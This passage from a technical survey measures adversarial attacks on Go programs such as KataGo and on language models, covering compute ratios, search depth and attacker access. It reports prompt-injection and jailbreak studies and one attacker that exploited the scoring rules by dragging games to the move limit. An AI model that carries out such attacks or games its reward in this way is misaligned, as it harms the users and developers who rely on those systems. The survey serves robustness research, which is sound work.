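| A100, 80 GB | 222.9 | 417.4 |
| Total | 933.0 | 1,304.9 |

One A6000 GPU-day equals 1.704 V100 GPU-days, so the attack used about 2,223 V100 GPU-days. The passing attack used 12 A6000 GPU-days, or 20.4 V100 GPU-days.

These conversion rates depend on the software and its settings as well as the hardware. Tseng and colleagues later used some H100s, a newer and more powerful processor, but had not tuned the software for them. Each H100 generated only 0.369 times as much training data per day as an A6000, so the team counts a day on an H100 as less than a day on a V100.

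The victim's training compute is harder to establish, because volunteers supplied the computers for the later part of its training. KataGo's records cover an earlier private run, which used 28 V100s for 14 days, 36 for 24 days and 46 for 119 days, a total of 6,730 GPU-days. The volunteers' run continued from there. By the time it produced the victim, KataGo had trained on 2.36 times as much data as in the private run. Wang and colleagues scaled up the GPU-days in proportion, which gave an estimate of 15,881.

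They consider this a lower bound, because the later data probably took more compute to generate. The volunteers' run searched more before each move and used only large networks, whereas the private run had started with small ones. However, KataGo saves compute by reusing results from earlier searches. If the volunteers' run benefited much more from this than the private run did, the estimate could be too high.

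| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's compute | 0.13% | 14.0% | – |
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Share of KataGo's games | 0.16% | 1.8% | – |
| V100 time per game | 19 seconds | 190 seconds | 24 seconds |

The cyclic attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training but less than 2% as many games, because each game took more compute, as the last row (compute divided by games) shows. Late in the attacker's training, KataGo was searching up to 131,072 visits per move, which made each game very compute-intensive. The attacker's network needs only about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's, so most of the attack's compute probably went to running KataGo.

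The passing attack's training compute was 0.13% of KataGo's. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at roughly the level of a weak professional. The 0.13% figure still counts all of KataGo's training compute, although the attack did not beat KataGo at superhuman strength.

The cyclic attack did, and its win rate rose long before training ended. The table gives results against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the added rule against passing too early.

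| V100 GPU-days of attacker training | Share of KataGo's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

Almost half of the compute went into the last step, which added less than two percentage points to the win rate at 4,096 visits. In that step the attacker was learning to beat KataGo when KataGo searched even more, which this win rate does not measure. Someone who only wanted to win most games at 4,096 visits could have stopped at 5% of KataGo's compute.

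Tseng and colleagues later revised the victim's cost. Their estimate starts from the last 118.5 days of the private run, when KataGo was using large networks and spent 5,451 GPU-days generating 761 million rows of training data. They assumed that each of the 1,669 million rows from the volunteers' run cost 1.25 times as much, because of the deeper search. The total is

$$6{,}730 + 1.25 \times 1{,}669 \times \frac{5{,}451}{761} \approx 21{,}700 \text{ GPU-days}.$$

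They call the factor of 1.25 a crude estimate. With their exact figure of 21,681, the cyclic attack's compute is 10% of the victim's instead of 14%.

### Training-compute robustness

A compute ratio means little without the win rate that the attacker achieved. Tseng and colleagues build this into a measure called training-compute robustness. Let $\pi$ be a victim that uses a fixed amount of compute per move, and let $T$ be a set of ways to train an attacker. The victim's robustness at level $p$ is

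$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{t \in T}\{\,C(t) : \text{the attacker from } t \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\},$$

where $C(t)$ is the training compute that method $t$ uses. The attacker may use no more compute per move than the victim. At $p = 0.05$, for example, $R_p$ is the smallest amount of training that produces an attacker with a 95% win rate. Dividing $R_p$ by the compute used to train the victim gives relative training-compute robustness, which is the lowest possible compute ratio for that win rate.

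Researchers cannot try every training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on $R_p$. The cyclic attack shows that KataGo's relative robustness was at most about 10% for a win rate of 95%. An attack that reached the same win rate with less compute could lower that bound, while failed attacks leave it unchanged.

At the 50% level, the relative measure cannot exceed 1, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training to get an equal player, which would win half the games. If the attacker may copy the victim's weights, it needs no training and the measure drops to zero.

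The definition does not include the cycle test. If someone trained a stronger Go player with half of KataGo's training compute, KataGo's measured robustness would fall, even if the new player exploited no particular flaw. To find out whether an attacker exploits a flaw, researchers still have to check for a cycle or study the games.

### Ratios for victims trained to resist attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that arise in the cyclic attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the updated networks. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. They note that each percentage point of win rate took more compute than it had against the undefended network.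 They thought that if KataGo trained much more on such positions, exploiting it might take too much compute to be practical.

Tseng and colleagues tested that possibility against newer versions of KataGo. They also trained their own defended version over nine rounds, in each round retraining KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new KataGo. The table uses their revised estimates of KataGo's training compute. Every attacker used 600 visits per move.

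| Victim | Attack | Attacker's GPU-days | Share of victim's compute | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 3,378 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,476 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
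| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round KataGo | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 7,337 | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine-round KataGo | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 7,337 | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round KataGo | Cyclic, trained separately | 1,401 | under 5% | 512 | 81% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then forbid KataGo from recapturing. Unlike the other attacks, it does not use a ring.

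The defences had some effect, but the ratio of attacker to victim compute partly hides it. The attack on the May 2024 network used 65% more compute than the original cyclic attack and won less often. Its ratio is still slightly lower, 9% instead of 10%, because KataGo's training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime.

The lowest ratios also apply only to victims with modest search. The separately trained cyclic attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The gift attack also did much worse against deeper search. KataGo is superhuman at 512 visits, so its losses there are serious, but they do not show that 5% or 6% of the victim's compute is enough to beat it at higher visit counts.

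How much more compute an attacker would need to succeed at those settings is hard to predict. The separately trained attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. Quadrupling the victim's visits to 1,024 then multiplied the compute needed by slightly more than four, mostly because the training games took more compute. At 4,096 visits, progress stalled. But the original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A flat training curve may therefore mean that the attacker has reached its limit or that it has not yet found an effective strategy. The ninth-round attacker shows that the nine-round victim does have a weakness at high visits, even though that attacker never trained against more than 512 visits.

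### What goes into the numerator and the denominator

Most of these attackers started from earlier ones, and the defended victims started from earlier versions of KataGo, so researchers have to decide how much of this inherited training to count. Tseng and colleagues report the compute used in every stage, which lets us see how much this choice changes the ratio. The table shows five possible ratios for the ninth-round attacker and its victim.

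| What is counted | Attack (GPU-days) | Victim or defence (GPU-days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inherited training, as the paper reports | 7,337 | 28,296 | 26% |
| Attacker's ninth round only | 1,005 | 28,296 | 4% |
| All of the attacker's training, but no attackers in the victim's total | 7,337 | 21,963 | 33% |
| All of the attacker's training, against everything spent on the defence | 7,337 | 6,615 | 111% |
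| Nine rounds of attack against nine rounds of retraining KataGo | 5,114 | 282 | 18 times |

The reported denominator includes the training of the original cyclic attacker and the attackers from the first eight rounds. This is reasonable because KataGo had to play against them to learn its defence. But the ninth-round attacker also inherited their training, so more than 6,300 GPU-days are counted in both the numerator and the denominator.

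The last row instead compares the compute used for attack and defence. Learning to defend against a known attacker took 8 to 85 GPU-days per round, while finding the next successful attack took 238 to 1,195. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the compute needed to find attacks limited how many rounds of defence they could run.

They also report that an attacker retrained against KataGo's defended network raised its win rate from 0% to 92% using 8% of the compute used for the defence. The 8% figure matches the attack on the May 2024 network. Retraining the original cyclic attacker against that network took 3,671 − 2,223 = 1,448 GPU-days, and KataGo's training after the defence began took 41,511 − 23,099 = 18,412 GPU-days.

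That denominator includes all of KataGo's training during the period as defence, although more than 99% of the games were ordinary self-play that also made KataGo stronger. If the special positions made up 0.3% of games and each game took about the same compute, the defence itself used only about 55 GPU-days, and the attack used 26 times as much. Neither figure is obviously right, because KataGo's developer would have run the ordinary games anyway, but those games may also have helped the network keep its general strength while it learned the defence.

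The estimate for the May 2024 network is also slightly inconsistent. Applied to the amount of training data given in the network's full name, the paper's formula yields about 38,300 GPU-days instead of 41,511. This would raise the 8% to 9.5%, but the choice of what to count changes the share much more.

Whether to count inherited training matters most for a version of KataGo built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board in small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained it to find out whether KataGo's usual convolutional network caused the weakness. Training took only 563 GPU-days. The attacker that beat it started from the original cyclic attacker, which had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train, and trained for another 409. It won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The attacker's training compute was 467% of the victim's (2,632 / 563) if the inherited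 training is included, and 73% if only the extra training is counted.

The 467% figure is a poor measure of how hard the transformer was to exploit. Anyone could match the transformer with 100% of its training compute by repeating that training, and an attack that needs less compute may well exist. The 73% figure understates the compute needed by someone who has no earlier attacker to start from. It is the relevant figure for someone who has one, which includes everyone once researchers have published an attacker.

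Both training runs used a slow number format by mistake, so these figures are the paper's estimates of the compute they would have needed with the faster format. The runs actually used 1,247 GPU-days for the victim and 711 for retraining the attacker. With these totals, the ratio is 57% without inherited training and 235% with it.

### Objections to the ratio

Published ratios usually count only the run that worked. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker that beat KataGo only with the added rule against early passing in place, but the cyclic attack's 2,223 GPU-days do not include that run. Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo's own network, and it made no progress in 50 million training steps. Someone attacking a new victim would not know in advance which runs would fail, so their compute budget would have to cover the failures too. To estimate that budget, researchers would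 need to report the total compute used across all attempts, or the share of runs that succeed with a given amount of compute.

The ratio also leaves out human effort. The gift attacker, for example, learned during training to drag games out to the move limit, because the program then scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues changed the scoring so that these games counted as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than an ordinary loss, and the share fell to zero. These changes used almost no compute, but someone had to notice and understand the problem. A Go expert on the team also learned to carry out several of the attacks by hand, which required no training compute. One took more than 20 attempts against KataGo with 512 visits, and another succeeded on the third attempt against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

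Inefficient training of the victim also makes the attacker's share of compute misleadingly small. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way as their transformer, for comparison. It took 121 GPU-days to become about as strong as an early version of the transformer, which had taken 301. An attack using the same amount of compute against each would therefore have a ratio about two and a half times as high against the convolutional network, even if the two were equally easy to exploit.

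More training of the victim can also lower the ratio if it improves ordinary play without removing the flaw. KataGo was already strong enough to beat the superhuman ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days. If an attack on that early version had taken 2,223 GPU-days, the ratio would have been over 400%. The same attack compute gives a ratio of 10% to 14% against the 2022 network because its developers kept training it. The transformer got better at Go as it trained, but it also became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attacker. Its growing training compute would have lowered the ratio each month even if an attack had become no easier to find.

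The absolute amount of compute may matter more to a real attacker, who can compare it with a budget without knowing how much compute the victim used. The attack on the transformer used the largest share of its victim's compute of any attack here, but it took 2,632 GPU-days, only 18% more than the original cyclic attack. On one V100, the passing attack would take three weeks and the original cyclic attack six years, or about five weeks on 64 V100s.

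The ratio is more useful to the victim's developer, who can spend a fixed share of the training budget on looking for flaws. The attack on the 2022 version of KataGo suggests that 5% could have been enough to find a serious flaw, if the developers had known how to search for it. Reporting the absolute amount of compute as well adds only one number and avoids most of the confusion.

### Attack budgets in other studies

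Some researchers train the attacker until it stops improving instead of choosing a budget. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes one side's policy in a two-player game, trains a PPO attacker on the other side until convergence, and reports the attacker's success rate as the policy's exploitability. Across three random seeds, a policy that had first learned to act alone was easier to exploit than almost all of the policies trained with an opponent. Training to convergence makes sense if attackers improve steadily and then stop, but it could end an attack too early in Go, where an attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then suddenly succeeded.

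Other methods find weaknesses without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches directly for situations that a victim handles badly, and contrasts it with the compute-intensive training behind the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero. The ratio of attacker to victim training compute is then zero, although the search still uses compute. A fair comparison would count all the compute used to find the weakness. It would also require checking that an opponent can bring about the situation within the rules, because the result is not a lower bound on exploitability if no opponent can.

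Budgets can also change which attack looks strongest. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences that protect language-model agents from malicious instructions in the material they read, compares several automated attacks. It first tested two attackers trained by reinforcement learning with the same budget as its own method, then with the larger budgets their developers had used. With the larger budgets, both attackers did better against nearly every defence, one of them substantially, although AutoDojo's own attack remained the strongest against eight defences. Comparing attacks at equal budgets shows which is more efficient, but it may understate how much damage the less efficient ones can do.

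The most systematic work on relative compute also concerns language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, mostly on classification tasks such as deciding whether an email is spam. They measured the share of correct answers that an automated attack turned into wrong ones, and plotted it against the attack's compute as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute. The success rate rose smoothly with compute, both for ordinary models and for models trained to resist attack, whereas progress in Go was sudden.

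Their numerator differs from the one in the Go studies because these attacks start again for each input, whereas Wang and colleagues trained an attacker once and could then use it in any number of games. In one set of tests, attacking a single example took on the order of a ten-millionth to a millionth of the model's pretraining compute. That is far less than the 10% for KataGo, but the total compute grows with every example the attacker wants to change. The ratios are also sensitive to mistakes in measuring compute. The researchers found a bug in the code that estimated it and had to correct the Pythia plots by hand.

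Howe and colleagues then compared the attack's cost with the cost of the defence, instead of the whole of pretraining. For each amount of compute spent on training a model to resist attack, they found how much the attacker needed for a 2% success rate. If $D$ is the defender's compute and $A$ the attacker's, the results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{\,s},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line on a plot with logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attack would then cost more in absolute terms but half as much relative to the defence, so the two measures would disagree about whether the model had become more robust.

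For the same amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, defending a sufficiently large model could eventually take less compute than attacking it. Their largest models had 12 to 14 billion parameters. Size did not reliably help models that had not been trained to resist attacks. On the spam task, one Pythia model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size.

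## Thinking time during play on each side

A program that searches before each move may choose different moves with 100 visits than with 10,000. It is therefore a different policy at each setting, with its own best response and exploitability. A win rate against KataGo is incomplete without the number of visits KataGo used. The attacker's visits matter too, since it usually also searches. Visits are a better unit than seconds because a program with a time limit also plays differently on a faster computer.

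### KataGo with up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues ran their cyclic attacker at 600 visits per move against KataGo's June 2022 network, with and without the hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing too early.

| Rule against early passing | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
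| Yes | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| No | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| No | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| No | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| No | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which suit small samples and extreme win rates. The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors would be zero for an attacker that wins every game. The Clopper–Pearson method instead looks for the lowest true win rate that could plausibly have produced the result. For $k$ wins in $n$ games, the lower limit $p_L$ solves

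$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025,$$

and the upper limit solves the matching equation for $k$ or fewer wins. If the attacker wins all $n$ games, the equation reduces to $p_L^{\,n}=0.025$, which gives 99.6% for 1,000 games.

More search clearly helps KataGo, because the intervals for the attacker's win rate at one and ten million visits lie entirely below the interval at 4,096. But the benefit is small for the amount of added search, since KataGo needed about 2,400 times as many visits to lower the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. The win rate was 10 percentage points lower at ten million visits than at one million, but that difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the results do not establish a further decline. Wang and colleagues would have needed about 270 games at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.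 The two settings also used different numbers of parallel search threads, 10 and 1,024, and heavy parallelism can make each visit less useful.

The small samples also weaken the lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker played each colour equally often, the bottom of each interval gives a lower bound on KataGo's averaged exploitability, which has a maximum of 1. This bound is 0.92 at 4,096 visits and 0.15 at ten million. The true exploitability may be close to 1 at both settings. The bound is lower at ten million visits because the attack was less successful and the sample was only 50 games.

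At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so a game in which KataGo makes 120 moves would last at least five days. The developers of ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search, even in matches against professionals. Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but is not a practical defence against this attack.

KataGo's search relies on its network to evaluate the positions where the search stops, and the network misjudges large rings of stones. With 4,096 visits, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and then the estimate drops sharply, often only one move before it loses the ring. Deeper search can reveal the danger in time to save the stones, but only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

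### More search for the attacker

Wang and colleagues also varied the attacker's visits while keeping KataGo at 4,096. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits. More than 600 did not help and may have hurt slightly, but about 150 games per setting were too few to detect a small change. They suggest that the attacker's strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that the attacker's search models the victim as not searching, so extra visits would explore replies that KataGo will not make.

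An attacker can still need some search to be effective. The attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against their nine-round KataGo won 81% of games with 600 visits, but only 13% without search. An attacker's result at one search setting is therefore not a reliable guide to its results at others, even against the same victim.

### Inference-compute robustness

Tseng and colleagues define a victim's inference-compute robustness to a fixed attacker $\tau$ as the rate at which the victim's win rate $w_\tau(n)$ rises as it uses more compute per move, measured in visits $n$. Their overall measure is the slowest rise across all the attackers under consideration.

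A copy of the victim, held at a fixed number of visits, provides a baseline. The copy is one possible attacker, so the slowest rise in the victim's win rate across all attackers cannot be faster than the rise against the copy. Tseng and colleagues hold the copy at 512 visits. The victim wins half of its games against the copy when it also uses 512 visits, and more as its visits increase. If its win rate rises much more slowly against a trained attacker than against the copy, the victim lacks inference-compute robustness. All of the defended victims that Tseng and colleagues tested failed this test against the strongest attackers, and needed more search to beat those attackers than to beat their own copies.

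The measured rate of improvement is zero both for a victim that wins every game at every setting and for one that always loses. Readers therefore need the win rates themselves to interpret the measure.

### Attacks that fade and attacks that persist

Attacks on defended versions of KataGo differ greatly in how effective they remain against deeper search. The attacker used 600 visits in each case below.

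| Victim | Attack | Win rate at 512 victim visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-round KataGo | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine-round KataGo | Cyclic, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |

Against the same nine-round victim, the separately trained attack almost disappears at 4,096 visits, while the ninth-round attack still wins often at 65,536.

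A win rate measured at a single setting can therefore mislead in either direction. Someone who tested the separately trained attacker only at 512 visits might conclude that it could beat the victim at any practical setting, while a test only at 4,096 might lead them to conclude that the defence had worked, even though another attacker wins more than half of its games there. A high win rate at one setting is also a poor guide to which attacks will keep working at others. A third attacker, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed at high visits.

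Sample size matters here too. Wang and colleagues' retrained attacker, which had won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, won only 7 of 40 at 100,000 (interval 7% to 33%). The attack had clearly weakened, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Before retraining, the attacker had won about 6% of 2,050 games when the same network used almost no search, and none of 50 when it used 32 visits. This does not show that the extra visits helped the network, because no wins in 50 games is consistent with a true win rate of up to 7%.

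The same visit count also produces different playing strength in different networks. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, but estimate that their vision transformer needs 32,768 to match top human players. By these figures, a win at 512 visits is a win against a superhuman program if the opponent is KataGo, but not if it is the transformer.

### Why practice games become more expensive

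Training an attacker against a victim that searches requires running that search on every victim move. Suppose each player makes $m$ moves in a game. The compute for one practice game is roughly

$$C \approx m\,(n_V c_V + n_A c_A),$$

where $n_V$ and $n_A$ are the victim's and attacker's visits per move, and $c_V$ and $c_A$ are the average compute per visit. With the attacker at 600 visits, raising the victim's from 4 to 8 barely changes the total. Raising them from 4,096 to 8,192 nearly doubles it.

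Tseng and colleagues adjusted their training schedule for this reason. They usually moved an attacker to a harder setting once it won 75% of its games, but they raised the threshold to 90% for victims with many visits, typically 512 or more. Staying longer at an easier setting meant the attacker learned slightly less from each game, but each game took less compute. Moving on too early could also disrupt learning. When they raised the victim's visits from 128 to 256 while training the gift attacker, its win rate dropped sharply and it learned poorly until they went back to 128.

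This makes weaker results at high visits hard to interpret, including those against the nine-round KataGo and AlphaZero. The victim may be robust at high visits, or the attacker may have trained too little at that setting.

### Reasoning time in language models

Reasoning language models write intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are a rough counterpart to visits, and developers can let the models write more of them. Studies of these models usually measure the share of attacks that succeed. This share is not exploitability in the strict sense, because most of the tasks have no game value to compare it with, but researchers can use it to test whether extra thinking protects a fixed model.

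*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that letting a model reason for longer often makes it harder to attack. The researchers varied the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning by two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not trained to resist these attacks. When the rules the model had to follow were unambiguous, more reasoning usually reduced the attacks' success, in many cases almost to zero. It did not help much when an attacker could exploit an ambiguity in the rules. Some attacks also worked by making the model reason less. Unusually long reasoning on a particular input often went with more successful attacks, apparently because the model was stuck in an unproductive loop.

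The study also had 40 people attack models without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between showed no steady trend. When the researchers tried successful attacks at other levels, the attacks worked less often against models that reasoned more, with little difference among the top three levels.

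Later studies found limits to this benefit. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 openly available models. More reasoning helped the models ignore planted instructions and keep secrets, but made little difference to whether they refused harmful requests. If attackers could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step was another chance to write something unsafe. Wu and colleagues note that unsafe text in the reasoning does not always lead to practical harm, so this measure can overstate the danger.

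In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra compute mainly helps models that already have some robustness. In their tests with manipulated images, longer reasoning did little for an ordinary model but helped considerably after they had trained its image-processing component to resist manipulation. This fits the results in Go, where search could not easily make up for a network that misjudged the position. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) argues that longer reasoning can even make safety failures worse.

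Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel to the KataGo tests in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained an attacker to plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads, then froze the attacker and ran it against the same model at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The attacker's overall success fell only slightly as effort increased, on both sets of tasks. The attack seems to persist rather than fade as the model reasons more, although three effort settings on one model cover a much narrower range than the Go experiments.

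Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that more effort made models safer when a harmful request was scattered across a long text, but the gains diminished and some failures remained at the highest setting. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, a browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on resisted every attack with thinking off and nearly every attack with thinking on. The difference was tiny, so it is weak evidence that thinking does harm, but it shows that thinking did not eliminate failures.

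These studies support testing a model at several reasoning levels rather than assuming that it is safer at a higher level, especially against an attacker trained to attack it.

### A reporting checklist

The Go experiments suggest a minimum set of facts to publish with any attack on an agent that searches. Most of these facts also apply to reasoning models, with reasoning effort in place of visits.

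| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the victim, the rules, and its playing strength at the tested settings | The same visit count can make one network superhuman and leave another well below that level |
| The attacker's training compute, in absolute terms and as a share of the victim's | A win is more serious if little training was enough |
| The highest number of visits the victim used during the attacker's training | A failure above that level may reflect a lack of practice |
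| Visits per move for both sides in the tests | Each setting is a different policy |
| Results at several victim settings, including the highest in practical use | A single setting cannot separate fading attacks from persisting ones |
| Wins, games played and a 95% interval for each setting | A win rate from 50 games may be off by more than 10 percentage points |

For language models, the list should also include the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that in tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the chance that at least one attack succeeded rose several-fold between the first attempt and the 200th.

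OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models. It gives success rates but does not state how much reasoning the victims used. It compares the attacker's training compute to that of some of the company's largest post-training runs, without a figure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, now resists nearly all of the attacker's direct attempts to plant instructions. Results at several effort levels would show whether that resistance depends on long reasoning. Results from a newly trained attacker would be needed as well, since KataGo also learned to beat the attackers it had trained against and then lost to new ones.

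## What the attacker is allowed to know

Exploitability measures how well an opponent who knows a policy completely can do against it. Real attackers usually know less, and learn about the victim by watching it, playing against it or running a copy of it. Their access affects how much of the victim's weakness they can find and how many games they need to find it, but it doesn't change how exploitable the victim is.

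### Five levels of access

| Access | What the attacker can learn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observing play | The victim's moves in games against others | A Go expert who learned the cyclic attack from game records |
| Playing games | The victim's replies in situations the attacker brings about | The DQN attackers against Solly |
| Querying action probabilities | How likely the victim is to take each action in a given situation | Local best response, ISMCTS-BR, exact calculation |
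| Gray-box | The network's outputs on any input | The attacks on KataGo |
| White-box | The weights and internal activations as well | Attackers in simulated football that read the victim's activations |

Methods that query the victim's action probabilities differ in how many they need. Local best response (LBR) needs them for every hand the victim could hold, but only in situations that come up in the hand being played. An exact calculation needs them in every situation the attacker can steer play into, which is why Johanson and colleagues needed the cooperation of the competition programs' developers. Neither method needs the victim's weights. A plain learner such as a DQN needs only the victim's moves, so it could attack a program on someone else's server if the server allowed enough games.

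For a program that searches, the network's outputs are only part of the policy, because the search can change which move the program plays. A gray-box attacker knows which moves KataGo's network rates highly, but has to simulate the search to predict KataGo's move.

The gray-box label also doesn't cover access to earlier versions of the victim, which Wang and colleagues used in their training curriculum. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker against only the final version of their nine-round KataGo. It won 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, while the attacker that had trained against each version in turn won 42% even at 65,536 visits. The more successful attacker also used about five times as much compute, so access to earlier versions may explain only part of the gap.

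"Black-box" is an even looser term, which can mean unlimited games against the victim or almost no contact with it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that attackers who build a substitute for the victim need at least pairs of observations and actions. It also studies an attacker who can disturb what the victims observe but cannot read those observations.

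### What extra access is worth

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can learn to beat a trained agent just by playing against it. The victims were simulated robots that had learned physical contests through self-play. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacker took the blocker's place and used PPO to learn from the runner's moves, without access to the runner's network. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never having learned to stand up, and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

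When the runner could not see its opponent's position, it won 99% of games against the same attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims. They did less well in some other contests. In sumo between humanoid robots, they won 62% and 45% of games against two of the three victims, lower rates than ordinary opponents achieved.

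Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, tried to build a stronger attacker with the same access. Their attacker trains a second network to imitate the victim and uses its predictions when choosing a move. In an enhanced version, the imitator is also trained to play well against the attacker. The table shows each attacker's wins over 1,000 games. The "changed reward" column shows results for an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, which also rewards the attacker for lowering the victim's score.

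| Contest | Gleave and colleagues' method | Changed reward | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Runner and blocker | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo, but its basic version lowered the rate by ten points in the runner's contest. In four-legged sumo, most of the later attackers' games were draws. The 56% win rate for Gleave and colleagues' method in the runner's contest is 30 points below their own result, the best of five training runs. Differences between runs or implementations may therefore matter as much as the imitator does.

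Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, varied the level of access directly. They trained 20 agents to play simulated football, then trained four kinds of attacker against each, all with PPO:

- The black-box attacker saw only the game.
- The second attacker also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing.
- The third saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network.
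- The fourth saw all of this information.

All three kinds of attacker with extra access finished with higher scores than the black-box attackers. Those that saw activations did best, scoring as well after 5 million time steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million. The results are learning curves in net points per game, so they can't be compared directly with win rates in other studies.

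These attackers read the victim's activations without breaking the rules of the game. Both players see the same football pitch, so anyone with the victim's weights could calculate its activations from what they already see. Reading the activations therefore makes a best response easier to learn but doesn't raise the most it can earn. In poker, the activations would depend on the victim's private cards, so an attacker that read the activations could win more than any legal opponent. Its winnings would then no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

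White-box access was less useful in Casper and colleagues' other experiments. They trained attackers to alter the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it produced toxic text. Attackers that could also read the activations learned faster, but after 150,000 steps they performed about as well as those that couldn't. When the researchers trained a simulated robot to be more robust, they found no clear benefit from using white-box attackers instead of black-box ones.

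Older work compares access levels for attackers who alter the victim's input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested such attacks on agents that play Atari games, with and without access to the victim's network. Altering the image an agent receives is not a move in the game, so a successful attack of this kind does not give a lower bound on exploitability.

### Predicting a victim that searches

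Two attackers with the same gray-box access can get very different results if one predicts the victim more accurately. Wang and colleagues' passing attacker won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used a model of the victim that takes less compute but ignores KataGo's search. It won 88% when it used the full model.

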